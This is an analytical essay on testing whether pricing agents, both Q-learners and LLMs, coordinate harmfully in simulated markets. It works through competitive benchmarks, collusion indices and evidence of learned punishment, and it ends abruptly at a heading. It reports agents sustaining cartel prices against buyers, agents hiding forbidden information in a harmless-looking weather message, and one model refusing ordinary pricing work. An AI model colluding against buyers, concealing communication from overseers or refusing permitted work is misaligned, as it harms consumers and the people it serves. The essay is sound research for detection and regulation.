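# Testing for malicious coordination among learning agents in markets, and why a simulation that finds none does not rule it out

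## What is being tested: markets, learning agents and harmful coordination

Firms increasingly leave prices, bids and trades to learning agents, which are programs that change their choices with experience. Some learn by trial and error. A Q-learning program, for example, keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and increasingly picks the best one. Others are LLM agents, in which a large language model receives written instructions (a prompt) and the recent history of the market, and outputs a price. When several sellers in one market use learning agents, the agents respond to one another, and in many experiments they settle on prices that profit the sellers at the buyers' expense. Researchers therefore put groups of agents into simulated markets to test whether they coordinate in harmful ways. A simulation may miss coordination that would appear in the real market,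 or produce coordination that a real market would break up.

Suppose a retailer wants an LLM agent to set its online prices. Its engineers first test four copies of the agent against one another in a simulated market, in 20 runs of 200 periods each. Average profit is slightly below the level economists expect from ordinary competition. The retailer tells the competition authority that its agents did not collude, and the authority asks what the runs prove.

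The exchange is invented, but regulators do expect firms to examine such software before relying on it. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority, suggests that firms stress-test the wording of their prompts and consider including explicit bans on collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last revised August 2026) quotes an official at the US Department of Justice as saying, "'The model did it' is not compliance." To answer the authority in the exchange, the retailer needs a benchmark for competition and a way to measure distance from it, and it needs to be clear about what it is denying.

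### Price competition and its benchmarks

In most of these tests, sellers set prices and buyers choose among the sellers, which economists call Bertrand competition. In its simplest version, two sellers offer the same good at the same cost. Each can take every buyer by charging a cent less than the other, so the price falls until it equals cost. Products usually differ a little in brand, convenience or taste, so a seller who charges more than its rivals loses only some of its buyers. Prices then settle above cost at the Nash price, where no seller in a one-period market could gain by changing its price alone. This is the competitive benchmark, and any price above it is "supracompetitive", whatever the cause. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is higher still.

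For example, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) places LLM agents in a market with four sellers, expanding a two-seller market that earlier researchers had built for Q-learning. Each seller offers one product of quality 2 that costs 1 to make. A differentiation parameter, set to 0.25, controls how attached buyers are to a particular product. The smaller it is, the more buyers switch products over a small price difference. Buyers can also buy nothing, an outside option worth 0.

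The demand formula, called logit, gives each seller a weight of exp((2 − p)/0.25), where p is its price. The weight shrinks as the price goes up. Not buying has a weight of exp(0), which is 1. Buyers divide in proportion to the weights, so a seller's share is

q = own weight ÷ (sum of the four sellers' weights + 1)

and its profit per period is (p − 1) × q.

If all four charge 1.331, each has a weight of about 14.5. The four weights and the 1 for not buying add up to about 59, so each seller gets 0.246 of the buyers and earns 0.0815. Could one of them do better by moving alone? Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives a rule for a seller's best price:

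p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q)

When q is 0.246, the rule gives a price of 1.331, which the seller already charges. No seller can gain by changing its price alone, so 1.331 is the Nash price. This price is a third above cost, so a margin over cost is not by itself evidence of collusion.

A single owner of all four products would set prices by a different rule, p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 4q), because the owner loses nothing when a buyer switches between its products. Under this rule the price settles at 2.054. Each product then sells to 19.1 per cent of buyers and earns 0.2011, about two and a half times the Nash profit. Nearly a quarter of buyers buy nothing, compared with less than 2 per cent at the Nash price.

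In some markets, sellers compete on quantity instead of price. Under this Cournot competition, each seller decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. Sellers show restraint by producing less than the competitive quantity, and retaliate by producing much more. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report to the European Commission, finds no simple answer to whether sellers collude more easily on price or on quantity. A seller gains less by cheating on a quantity cartel, because the price adjusts so that its rivals' output sells too. But the rivals also have a harder time punishing it, because it can cut its own output to limit its losses.

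The gain from coordinating can also be much smaller. When two sellers have constant costs and face a linear demand curve, a perfect quantity cartel earns them only an eighth more than competing on quantity does. A tester who moves to this kind of market should expect the same degree of coordination to raise profits by much less.

### Why repetition lets sellers hold prices up

Sellers cannot sustain the monopoly price in a single period, because each would earn more by undercutting the others. Suppose all four charge 2.054 and one then lowers its price. Its three rivals each have a weight of 0.806, which together with the 1 for not buying comes to 3.42, and the best-price rule gives a price of about 1.605. At that price the seller attracts 59 per cent of all buyers and its profit rises from 0.201 to about 0.355, while each rival's profit drops to about 0.10.

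Repetition changes the sum because rivals can answer. Call δ, the discount factor, the weight a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose that all four charge 2.054 as long as everyone always has, and that after any cut they go back to 1.331 for good. A seller who stays in line earns

0.2011 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 0.2011/(1 − δ)

A seller who cheats earns 0.355 once and the Nash profit ever after:

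0.355 + 0.0815 × δ/(1 − δ)

Multiply both by (1 − δ) and compare. Staying in line pays if

δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.2011)/(0.355 − 0.0815) = 0.154/0.2735 ≈ 0.56

The fraction divides the immediate gain from cheating by the difference between the profit from cheating and the profit the cheater earns afterwards.

A discount-factor threshold of 0.56 is low. Using Ivaldi and colleagues' formula for converting discount factors into interest rates, the threat of a return to the Nash price deters a seller from undercutting unless its money could earn about 78 per cent or more between price changes. Money earns far less than that in a day or an hour, which is how often pricing software may change prices. In their base case, where sellers offer identical goods, the threshold is 1 − 1/n for n sellers, or 0.75 for four. The threshold is lower here because the goods are differentiated, so a seller that cuts its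 price wins a little over half of the buyers rather than all of them.

Milder punishments deter less. If the rivals charge the Nash price for one period and then return to the higher price, the seller that cut its price gains 0.154 and then loses only 0.12, so the cut is profitable however patient the seller is. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter the cut, but only if δ exceeds 0.74. Seeing an agent react to a price cut is therefore not enough to show that its reaction deters such cuts.

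Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for effective retaliation. A seller that cheats by cutting its price must lose enough to be deterred, and its rivals must find it in their own interest to retaliate once the cut has happened. A return to the Nash price meets the second condition because each seller is then doing the best it can given the others' prices. A price war below the Nash price hurts the cheat more, but the rivals need a longer-term reason to carry it out because they lose money too.

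None of this means that sellers will collude, because competing in every period also remains a stable outcome at any level of patience, as Ivaldi and colleagues stress. Theory gives little guidance on which outcome a given market will reach, which is the main reason for running experiments. A researcher sets a Q-learner's discount factor as a number, but Lee's LLM agents had only a prompt instruction to maximise profit "over the long run" and a note that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. The experimenter has to find out whether such an agent behaves as if δ were above 0.56.

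### Two indices that can disagree

Researchers usually report where a market ended up on a scale from competition to monopoly. There are two common versions:

price index = (average price − Nash price)/(monopoly price − Nash price)

profit index = (average profit − Nash profit)/(monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Both measures equal 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. Between those outcomes they rise together, but at different rates. Above the monopoly price they diverge, because profit falls as buyers leave the market. The table shows this for the four-seller market when all sellers charge the same price. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay.

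| Price all four charge | Share of buyers who buy | Profit per seller | Price index | Profit index | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.331 (Nash) | 98% | 0.0815 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 1.80 | 90% | 0.180 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 2.054 (monopoly) | 76% | 0.201 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 2.71 | 19% | 0.081 | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 2.80 | 14% | 0.063 | 2.03 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 3.00 | 7% | 0.034 | 2.31 | −0.40 | 0.02 |

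At a price of 2.80, each seller's weight is 0.041, so each sells to 3.5 per cent of buyers at a margin of 1.80 and earns 0.063. The price index is about 2, and buyers have lost nearly everything the market had to offer them. But each seller earns less than the Nash profit, so the profit index is −0.15, and someone who saw only that index would think competition was a little fiercer than the Nash benchmark. At a price of 2.71, the profit index is zero to two decimals, as it would be in a perfectly competitive market.

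Lee ran almost the experiment described in the retailer's report. Four copies of GPT-5 nano, a cheap OpenAI model, averaged a profit index of −0.15 over 20 runs of 200 periods. Their average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price. On average, buyers ended up slightly worse off than under a perfect cartel, although 20 runs leave enough uncertainty that they may have done somewhat better.

The average also obscures large differences between the runs. Fourteen of the 20 drifted to prices between 2.8 and 3.2 and two fell below cost, but the remaining four came close to the monopoly profit. A firm that summarised these runs as "profit index −0.15, no collusion" would have concealed four markets that look like cartels and fourteen that were worse for buyers than a cartel. Lee proposes publishing both indices and sorting the runs into categories, so that overpriced markets are not mistaken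 for competitive ones. Any report of a null result, meaning a study that looked for coordination and found none, should include at least both indices and this sorting.

### Four things "no collusion" can mean

Better indices would still leave the authority unsure of what the retailer is claiming. "Our agents did not collude" may be any of these statements:

- Prices did not rise above the Nash price. This is a claim about outcomes. It denies collusion in the sense Fish and colleagues use, which they take from earlier work by Abada and co-authors: supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without human design.
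- Nobody enforced the high prices. Prices may have been high, but a seller who cut its price would have met no response that made the cut unprofitable.
- The agents made no agreement. They may have restrained themselves, even punished one another, but they exchanged no messages to that effect.
- Nobody meant to harm buyers, and no agent knowingly broke a rule. This concerns what operators wanted and what agents had grounds to know.

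Each of these can hold while another fails. The difference between outcomes and enforcement has caused the most confusion. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, the economist Harrington (2019) defines collusion as a scheme of reward and punishment, in which a seller expects rivals to keep their prices high if it does the same and to retaliate if it cuts. Such a scheme produces high prices, but so can other things. Sellers who persuade the government to impose a price floor, for example, get supracompetitive prices without colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) applies the same view to learning agents. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against two different kinds of rival, then paired each resulting agent with a copy of itself. Both pairs earned nearly the full monopoly profit, and no index of prices or profits could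 have told them apart, but they responded differently to a price cut. In one pair, the rival did not react and the cut was profitable. In the other, the rival matched the cut, which made cutting unprofitable in some of the training runs.

Enforcement is also a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no verdict hides. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied two sellers that used a more modern trial-and-error method and found that punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations. In the rest, punishment did not support the high prices, but the profit from deviating was typically on the order of hundredths of a per cent. A learner may never detect a gain that small, and buyers pay much the same whether or not punishment supports the prices.

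Enforcement can also occur without high prices. Two agents that would punish any price cut can spend a whole test in a price war, at prices that look perfectly competitive, because one of them happened to start low. The retailer's price index would be near zero, but the agent would still be disposed to police a cartel in the real market.

Collusion is explicit when sellers agree through messages to restrain competition, and tacit when the restraint rests only on how they respond to one another. Ivaldi and colleagues note that tacit collusion need not involve any collusion in the legal sense, and suggest that lawyers might prefer the term "tacit coordination". The distinction matters because competition law mostly targets the agreement. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, notes that methods that reach the same outcome without an agreement are legal under the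 current theory. Some regulators have broader powers. The CMA, for example, may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without showing whether any understanding was tacit or explicit.

The line is also less clear for software than it was for people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that it may break down for agents that communicate in very different ways from us. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. An innocent message log is therefore only weak evidence that there was no agreement. Even a log full of price-fixing talk does not show that anyone paid more, since the agents may have undercut each other as soon as they had agreed.

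Intent is the hardest of the four to infer from agents' behaviour, and what they write is not a reliable guide to it either. Lee's agents wrote short notes to themselves each period. The DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion in about a third of their notes. In half of their markets, they repeatedly undercut each other by one cent until prices settled between 1.21 and 1.43, around the Nash price. The agents in those markets described this competitive result as tacit collusion. The GPT agents almost never used the word "collusion", although their prices harmed buyers far more.

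Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A consumer group cares mainly about prices, while a prosecutor looks for an agreement. Someone who has to fix the market needs to know about enforcement because, as Tran and Yu point out, an enforced cartel calls for a different remedy than high prices that persist because agents misread their market.

### Malicious coordination and three hard cases

Malicious coordination is joint behaviour by which agents gain at outsiders' expense, where either an operator intends it or the agents pursue it despite having grounds to know that a rule forbids it. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion more broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their definition suits a survey of risks, but it is too broad for a test for bad actors and rule-breaking agents.

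The last clause applies differently to different software. A Q-learner has a table of payoffs and no access to any rule, so only its operator can make its behaviour malicious. Hammond and colleagues make the related point that it may be hard to ascribe any intent to collude to more basic systems. An LLM agent can read a rule, so a tester can put the ban on price-fixing in its prompt. This avoids relying on the weak argument that the agent has grounds to know the law simply because its training text discussed it. Lee's prompt contained no ban, so the study gives no evidence that an agent broke a rule it had seen, however high prices went in those markets.

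To be useful, the definition must sort awkward cases sensibly, such as identical agents that misread demand in the same way. Suppose four copies of one agent all greatly overestimate how attached buyers are to particular products, using a differentiation of 0.62 when the true figure is 0.25. If all four charge 1.80, each sells to 0.225 of the buyers and calculates its best price as 1 + 0.62/(1 − 0.225) = 1.80, so none changes its price. The profit index is then 0.82. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 would actually raise its profit from 0.18 to about 0.245. Its rivals have no plan to punish a cut, so they would not respond until they revised their beliefs.

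Something like this may explain some of the experimental results. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes a mechanism that Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling, in which agents that learn side by side make correlated errors and high prices survive without any punishment. The coordination in the worked case is harmful because the agents gain while buyers lose, but it is not malicious because nobody enforces, agrees to or intends it.

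A tester should still report it. The operator may have chosen identical agents because their errors coincide, in which case the outcome would be deliberate. Also, a self-play test guarantees that the error is shared, because the agent faces only copies of itself, while in the real market rivals running other software might correct it quickly. A more extreme case fails an earlier part of the definition. In four of Lee's 20 runs with Gemini, a Google model, all four sellers stayed at 3.00, the price they had happened to open with. Their outputs described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each seller was earning less than half the Nash profit, so there was no gain from conspiring.

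The next case is an agent that only follows a leader, which is not suspicious in itself. In the four-seller market, a seller's most profitable price is 1.331 when its rivals charge 1.331 and about 1.605 when they charge 2.054, so a purely competitive seller raises its price by about 0.38 for each unit that the others raise theirs. A follower needs explaining when it settles just below a leader's high price and stays there, since it could earn far more by cutting its price further.

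Lee's mixed markets had such followers. Where two Gemini sellers met two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini pair charged an average price of 1.85 and the DeepSeek pair charged 1.79. By charging six cents less, DeepSeek earned a profit index of 0.87, against Gemini's 0.59. After the opening phase, Gemini, the leader, responded to a new undercut with a price cut of its own only 22 per cent of the time. DeepSeek therefore gained the most without having led the price up, and Gemini's conduct did little to deter it from cutting further. Neither is malicious under the definition, because no operator wanted the outcome and no agent had seen a rule against it.

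Small changes in the facts can change the verdict. Tran and Yu count any response that makes a price cut unprofitable as enforcement, so a follower that blindly copies cuts as faithfully as increases is an enforcer, whatever its programmer intended. If an operator installs that rule to deter rivals from cutting prices, all the elements are present once prices rise. At the opposite extreme, Hammond and colleagues describe two simple pricing bots on Amazon that reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. That was joint behaviour and the price was certainly supracompetitive, but it is hard to see who gained.

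The definition is hardest to apply to an operator who picks software because it keeps prices high. Harrington describes an innocent version, in which two managers, each unaware of the other, adopt pricing software that neither understands. Profits dip, then climb, and both managers decide to keep it. They have selected for profit, which can rise for legitimate reasons, such as better estimates of demand or faster adjustment to costs. Neither is an adversarial operator, someone who chooses or sets up agents so that they will coordinate harmfully. But a manager could instead try out 20 packages in a simulated market and keep the one with the widest margins. If any of the 20 tends to form cartels, this procedure is likely to find it, even though no one has designed a cartel or asked for one.

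The definition requires that an operator intends the harm, so carelessness does not count. A manager who buys a package because the vendor promises that prices hold up wherever rivals also subscribe clearly intends it. A manager who sees a price index of 0.9 in a trial, suspects the reason and prefers not to ask is harder to classify. But renewing the contract after such a trial because of the high prices is closer to choosing the outcome than to overlooking it, and it seems right to count it as intent. The definition still excludes a merely negligent operator whose customers pay just as much, which is acceptable as long as nobody takes "not malicious" to mean "harmless".

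A simulated market can show what an operator could have known, but not why the operator chose one agent over another. To find out what the retailer could have known, the authority in the opening case would need the 20 runs in the retailer's letter and the results for every other agent and prompt the retailer tried before it settled on this one.

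## How trial-and-error learners arrive at high prices

Most of the evidence that software can learn to keep prices high without instructions comes from Q-learning. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing. Researchers favour it because it has few parameters and because they can read everything an agent has learned from its table. This lets them investigate why prices rose, which is much harder with a language model.

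### The table and the update

A Q-learning seller chooses from a short list of prices. Before each choice it looks at its situation, which in most of these experiments is the pair of prices that it and its rival charged last period. It keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. Each entry, written Q(s, p), estimates the total discounted profit the seller will earn if it charges price p in situation s and chooses well afterwards. With two sellers and 15 prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

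After each period the seller revises a single entry, the one for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in row s′]

Here α is the learning rate, the weight the seller gives to its latest experience. The profit is what the seller has just earned, δ is the discount factor, and s′ is the new situation, made up of the prices both sellers have just charged. The last term lets a seller learn about retaliation. If a price cut leads to a situation in which the rival also charges little, the entries in that row are low and pull down the entry for the cut.

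In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) simplify the market to two prices, the Nash price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. Sellers earn 0.3375 each if both charge the high price and 0.2229 each if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 0.3679 and the other 0.1180. The learning rate is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Each entry starts at the discounted profit the seller would earn if its rival priced at random forever, which is 4.555 for the high price and 5.908 for the low one.

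Suppose both sellers charged the high price last period and happen to do so again. The entry for the high price becomes

0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908) = 4.76

This is far below 5.908, so the seller still prefers the low price. If nothing else in the table changed, reversing that preference would take 22 such updates, and the rival's table would have to change at about the same time.

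A seller learns about a price only by trying it, so with some probability it ignores the table and picks a price at random. This probability falls as e^(−βt), where t is the period and β is a very small number. When β is 0.000004, the seller still picks at random two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2 per cent of the time after a million. Frick points out that sellers cannot learn to collude while their rivals price at random, because a random rival does not punish price cuts. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, where β is larger, no strategy that rewards high prices and punishes low ones is stable before period 6,633. A forgiving strategy, which returns to high prices after a punishment, becomes stable only from period 12,308.

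### Sellers that learn to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that started most of this debate. It used the two-seller market that Lee later expanded to four sellers, in which a perfect cartel earns 51 per cent more than competing sellers. The sellers chose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They knew nothing about demand, exchanged no messages and were not told to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended once both sellers' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

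The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across these combinations. In the most closely studied case, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. An extra seller that entered and left the market at random weakened collusion most. The index then fell below 0.60, and price cuts became profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

Profits this high could mean that the sellers had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that collusion depends on. Sellers with no memory of last period's prices cannot punish a price cut, and they earned only slightly more than the spacing of the available prices would produce without collusion. Impatient sellers, those with a low δ, have little reason to fear punishment, and the index was only 0.16 when δ was 0.35. Contrary to theory, the index rose slightly as δ fell further. Calvano and colleagues suspect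 that changing δ also changes how fast the sellers learn.

They then ran the finished strategies, forcing one seller to cut its price for a single period. In the most common case, both sellers had settled on 1.78. Whatever the size of the cut, the rival responded by lowering its own price by about 13 per cent, to 1.54. The seller that had made the cut priced just above its rival, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced that seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent. Across all sessions, even the best one-period cut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time. After a small cut, both sellers went below the price that had been forced on the first seller. This makes sense as a punishment but is hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

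The sellers in these experiments set their prices at the same time. Klein (2021) studied two Q-learning sellers that took turns, and the 2025 survey reports that they colluded too. When they had more prices to choose from, they increasingly settled into price cycles that stayed above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues caution that taking turns may itself make coordination easier, because each seller holds its price for two periods, and that real pricing software can change prices much faster.

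One problem with this result is that the learning was slow. With parameters in the middle of their range, it took 850,000 periods on average, or 97 years at one price change an hour, the pace Frick uses for comparison.

### High prices as a by-product of learning

Some high prices cannot result from collusion. In an early study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), Q-learners chose how much to produce, and they restricted output even when they had no memory and cared only about current profit. Such agents cannot punish one another, yet according to Calvano and colleagues, they restricted output even more than agents that could.

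Abada and Lambin reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of algorithms that operate batteries. The algorithms quickly arrived at decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin show that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than great sophistication. The 2025 survey also cites work in which Q-learners that kept experimenting often enough did not collude.

Exploration matters so much because each update changes only one entry in a seller's table. Suppose a seller tries a moderately low price while its rival charges even less. It sells little and records a poor result for that price. Later, both sellers charge high prices. The moderately low price would now win most of the buyers, but its entry still reflects the earlier failure, and the seller will not discover this unless it tries that price again. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge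 More*, give conditions on the table's entries under which high prices become permanent once experimentation ends.

Two sellers can also make this mistake together, through the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza describe. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *Algorithmic collusion* using sellers without memory that choose between a high price (cooperating) and a low price (defecting). While both charge the low price, they update the entry for that price every period and it falls, but the entry for the high price doesn't change. Once the two entries meet, both sellers switch to the high price at about the same time, because they have the same history, and find it profitable. A few experiments then make the low price look attractive again, so both return to it and its entry falls once more. The pair can keep alternating in this way. If they explore more, or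 start from neutral entries, they learn to charge the low price.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes produced high prices by choosing different starting values. They set every entry far above any profit the market could yield. Each price a seller tries then earns less than its entry, so the seller moves on to another price and explores without random experimentation. Prices ended up well above cost even when sellers had no memory or no interest in later profit. Prices fell when sellers updated every entry each period, using what the other prices would have earned.

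In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues call such outcomes spurious collusion and ask whether their own result was an example. They tested both methods of exploration in Asker and colleagues' market, where two sellers offer identical goods that cost 1 and buyers pay at most 2. With very high starting entries, sellers without memory charged far more than cost, but with random exploration they almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Sellers with memory showed the same contrast when they were impatient. As patience increased, the randomly exploring sellers with memory raised their prices until they earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit, and they punished forced price cuts. The sellers that had kept prices high without memory or patience did not punish such cuts.

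This is good evidence that the 2020 result does not rest on that flaw. It also shows how much depends on a detail that a programmer might choose without considering competition. Researchers still disagree about agents that update every entry. Den Boer and colleagues take them as a sign that slightly more intelligence is enough to restore competition. Calvano and colleagues reply that these agents still learned genuine collusion where it was feasible, even though Asker and colleagues had programmed them to assume competitive rivals.

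### Do the punishments show a cartel?

Den Boer and colleagues also dispute what a forced price cut can show. They construct two strategies for their two-price market that reproduce the familiar pattern. Both sellers start at the high price. When the first seller cuts, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, and the cut loses money if δ is above 0.27. But the first seller does not respond when the second cuts, so the second could charge the low price forever while the first kept its price high. The two strategies are therefore not an equilibrium. Anyone who forced a cut only on the first seller would wrongly conclude that they had found a stable cartel.

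The example shows that a test has to force each seller in turn to cut its price. It weakens Calvano and colleagues' conclusion less than it otherwise would, because they had a second piece of evidence. In 50.5 per cent of the sessions they studied most closely, each seller's strategy was the best reply to the other's, and the average profit index in those sessions was 0.85. At such prices, undercutting always raises a seller's profit in the period when it happens, so only the rival's later response can have made it unprofitable overall.

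Den Boer and colleagues found a similar share in their simulations. About 43 per cent ended with both sellers using punishing strategies that were best replies to each other. In nearly 4 per cent, both always charged the low price, and the remaining 53 per cent reached no equilibrium. The two teams therefore disagree less about how often Q-learners form a cartel than about whether "systematically", the word Calvano and colleagues used, fits something that happens about half the time.

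The objection that the cartel forms too late to matter to the sellers is harder to answer. When the discount factor δ is 0.95, den Boer and colleagues calculate that everything after period 165 adds at most 0.1 per cent to the value of a seller's profits, and the cartel forms hundreds of thousands of periods later. In the first 165 periods the sellers price almost entirely at random. Most of the available prices lie between the Nash and monopoly levels, so random pricing alone gives a profit index of about 0.50. If the available prices are instead centred on the Nash price, random pricing earns 22 per cent less than the Nash profit.

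A firm could avoid the wait by training its agent in a simulation first. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained agents with new partners. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The 2025 survey cites other work in which collusion broke down when agents moved from the training environment to the market. But Frick's faster learners weaken the objection, since the long wait is partly due to Q-learning.

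Den Boer and colleagues also ask why a firm would choose Q-learning. They tested it against Exp3, a standard alternative that picks each price with a probability that rises with its estimated past profit and gives extra weight to results from prices it seldom tries. With δ at 0.9999, a Q-learner facing a copy of itself scored 0.49 on an index of discounted profit over the whole run. When its rival switched to Exp3, the rival scored 0.62 and the Q-learner scored 0.26. With δ at 0.95, the choice made almost no difference because neither program had time to learn anything useful.

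The *Management Science* (2026) version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that competition authorities do not yet have reason to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that firms use to carry out a cartel agreement or program with collusive intent. It notes that the sellers in these experiments use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which suggests that real firms would need an explicit agreement to match these conditions. This is a persuasive argument against accidental cartels, but it is much less reassuring about an adversarial operator, who could arrange these conditions deliberately.

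### High prices without threats

High prices can also arise without poor learning or threats of punishment. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes recent findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

The usual measure is regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by charging the best single price throughout, given what its rivals charged. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per period shrinks towards zero whatever its rivals do. Exp3 has this guarantee.

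Sellers can have no regret, meaning that no fixed price would have earned them more, and still charge high prices. Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and buyers pay at most 1. In each period both sellers charge the same price and split the buyers equally, but that price varies. It is never below 0.368 (which is 1/e). The probability that it is above any price p between 0.368 and 1 is 0.368/p, and with probability 0.368 it is exactly 1. The average price is then 0.736, so each seller earns an average of 0.368 per period. A seller that fixed its price at p instead would win all the buyers whenever the other seller's price was above p, and would earn an average of p × 0.368/p = 0.368. Neither seller therefore has any regret, although buyers pay on average nearly three-quarters of the monopoly price of 1.

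But either seller could do much better with a simple rule: whatever price you were about to charge, charge slightly less. It would then win every buyer and nearly double its profit. Swap regret takes such rules into account. For a rule f that replaces each price p with another price f(p), it is

swap regret = the largest value, over all rules f, of the sum over periods of [profit from f(p) − profit from p]

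with the rivals' prices held as they were. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose average swap regret shrinks to zero whatever its rivals do.

If every seller uses such a learner, their joint behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of prices from which no seller could gain by any such replacement. In Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market, the only such pattern is both sellers charging the Nash price of 1.473, apart from rounding to the available prices. The highest available price is 1.97. Even against a rival charging 1.97, a seller's best price is 1.68, so it would gain by replacing any higher price with 1.68. Once neither seller charges more than 1.68, the best price is never above 1.56, and repeating this step brings the limit down to 1.473. The same argument rules out lower prices.

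The guarantee covers only the learner's own choices. Suppose the rival in this market is a program that always charges 1.64, whatever the learner does. The learner settles on its best reply, about 1.545, and has no swap regret. Both earn more than the Nash profit: the learner earns 0.295, about a third more, and the rival earns 0.237, 6 per cent more. The average profit index is 0.38. The rival could earn more in any single period by cutting its price, but a lasting cut would also bring the learner's price down, so the rival earns more by keeping its price fixed at a high level than by competing period by period.

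With identical goods, the effect can be larger. If the rival draws its price at random from the distribution in the earlier example, independently of what the learner does, the learner earns 0.368 from any price between 0.368 and just below 1. The rival can make the top of that range the learner's best choice by changing the odds slightly. The learner then sells at almost 1 when the rival draws a price of 1, and the rival sells at its own price the rest of the time. Each earns about 0.368 and buyers pay 0.736 on average, whereas competition would have driven the price down to cost, which is zero.

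An audit of the learner would find nothing wrong, because it is setting the most profitable prices it can against its rival. If a tester forced it to cut its price, the rival would not respond. The rival's program contains no punishment for price cuts, and on its own is just an odd way of setting prices. The harm comes from combining the two programs, so a firm would miss it by testing its learner only against copies of that learner.

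### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

A profit index of 0.4 could come from enforcement, poor learning or a committed rival. A tester who can retrain the agents can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. Retraining them without access to past prices removes the means of punishment, so prices that depended on it should fall, as they did for Calvano and colleagues. If prices stay high, the tester can make the agents explore more or let them update every entry, which should lower prices that resulted from poor learning. If prices are still high after that, the tester can replace the rival with a different program.

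The remedy also depends on the cause. If rivals enforce the high price, a regulator might limit what sellers can see of each other's recent prices. If the cause is poor learning, the seller has a reason to fix the software, because it could earn more by cutting its price. Better learning does not help against a committed rival, because the learner is already choosing well. A rule would have to bind the rival too, for instance by requiring every seller to use a no-swap-regret learner. A tester who receives only finished agents, or an LLM agent whose maker controls the training, cannot retrain them and has to work out the cause from how they respond to price cuts.

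## How language-model agents coordinate

Q-learners take hundreds of thousands of periods to form a cartel, which is one of the better reasons to doubt that firms will form one by accident. LLM agents remove that delay. Their developers have already trained them on a huge body of text, so a retailer can use them to set prices as soon as someone writes the instructions.

### What the agent reads and writes

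In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, a program builds a fresh prompt for each seller in every period. The prompt opens with the seller's goal of maximising long-run profit. It gives the unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and a table of the last 100 periods with both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profits. It also contains two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that the model wrote the period before. The model replies with its observations, new text for both files, and a price.

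The model does not change during a run and keeps no memory between periods, so all learning takes place through the table and the files. To test how much the files matter, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices in a market with no rival. It settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it had both files, but in only 6 of 12 when the program wiped them after every period.

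They had used the same kind of market to choose a model. Of the five they tried, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in every run. Two of the three runs with Claude 2.1 ended early because it refused to give pricing advice. Other testers would benefit from running this trial, because an agent that cannot find the best price when it has the market to itself may charge too much for reasons that have nothing to do with rivals. Lee's GPT-5 nano sellers, which often priced far above the monopoly level, might have failed it.

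The main experiment put two GPT-4 agents into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The agents could not exchange messages. The prompt did not describe the demand formula, reveal that the rival was software or suggest that price wars were worth avoiding.

### How one sentence changes the price

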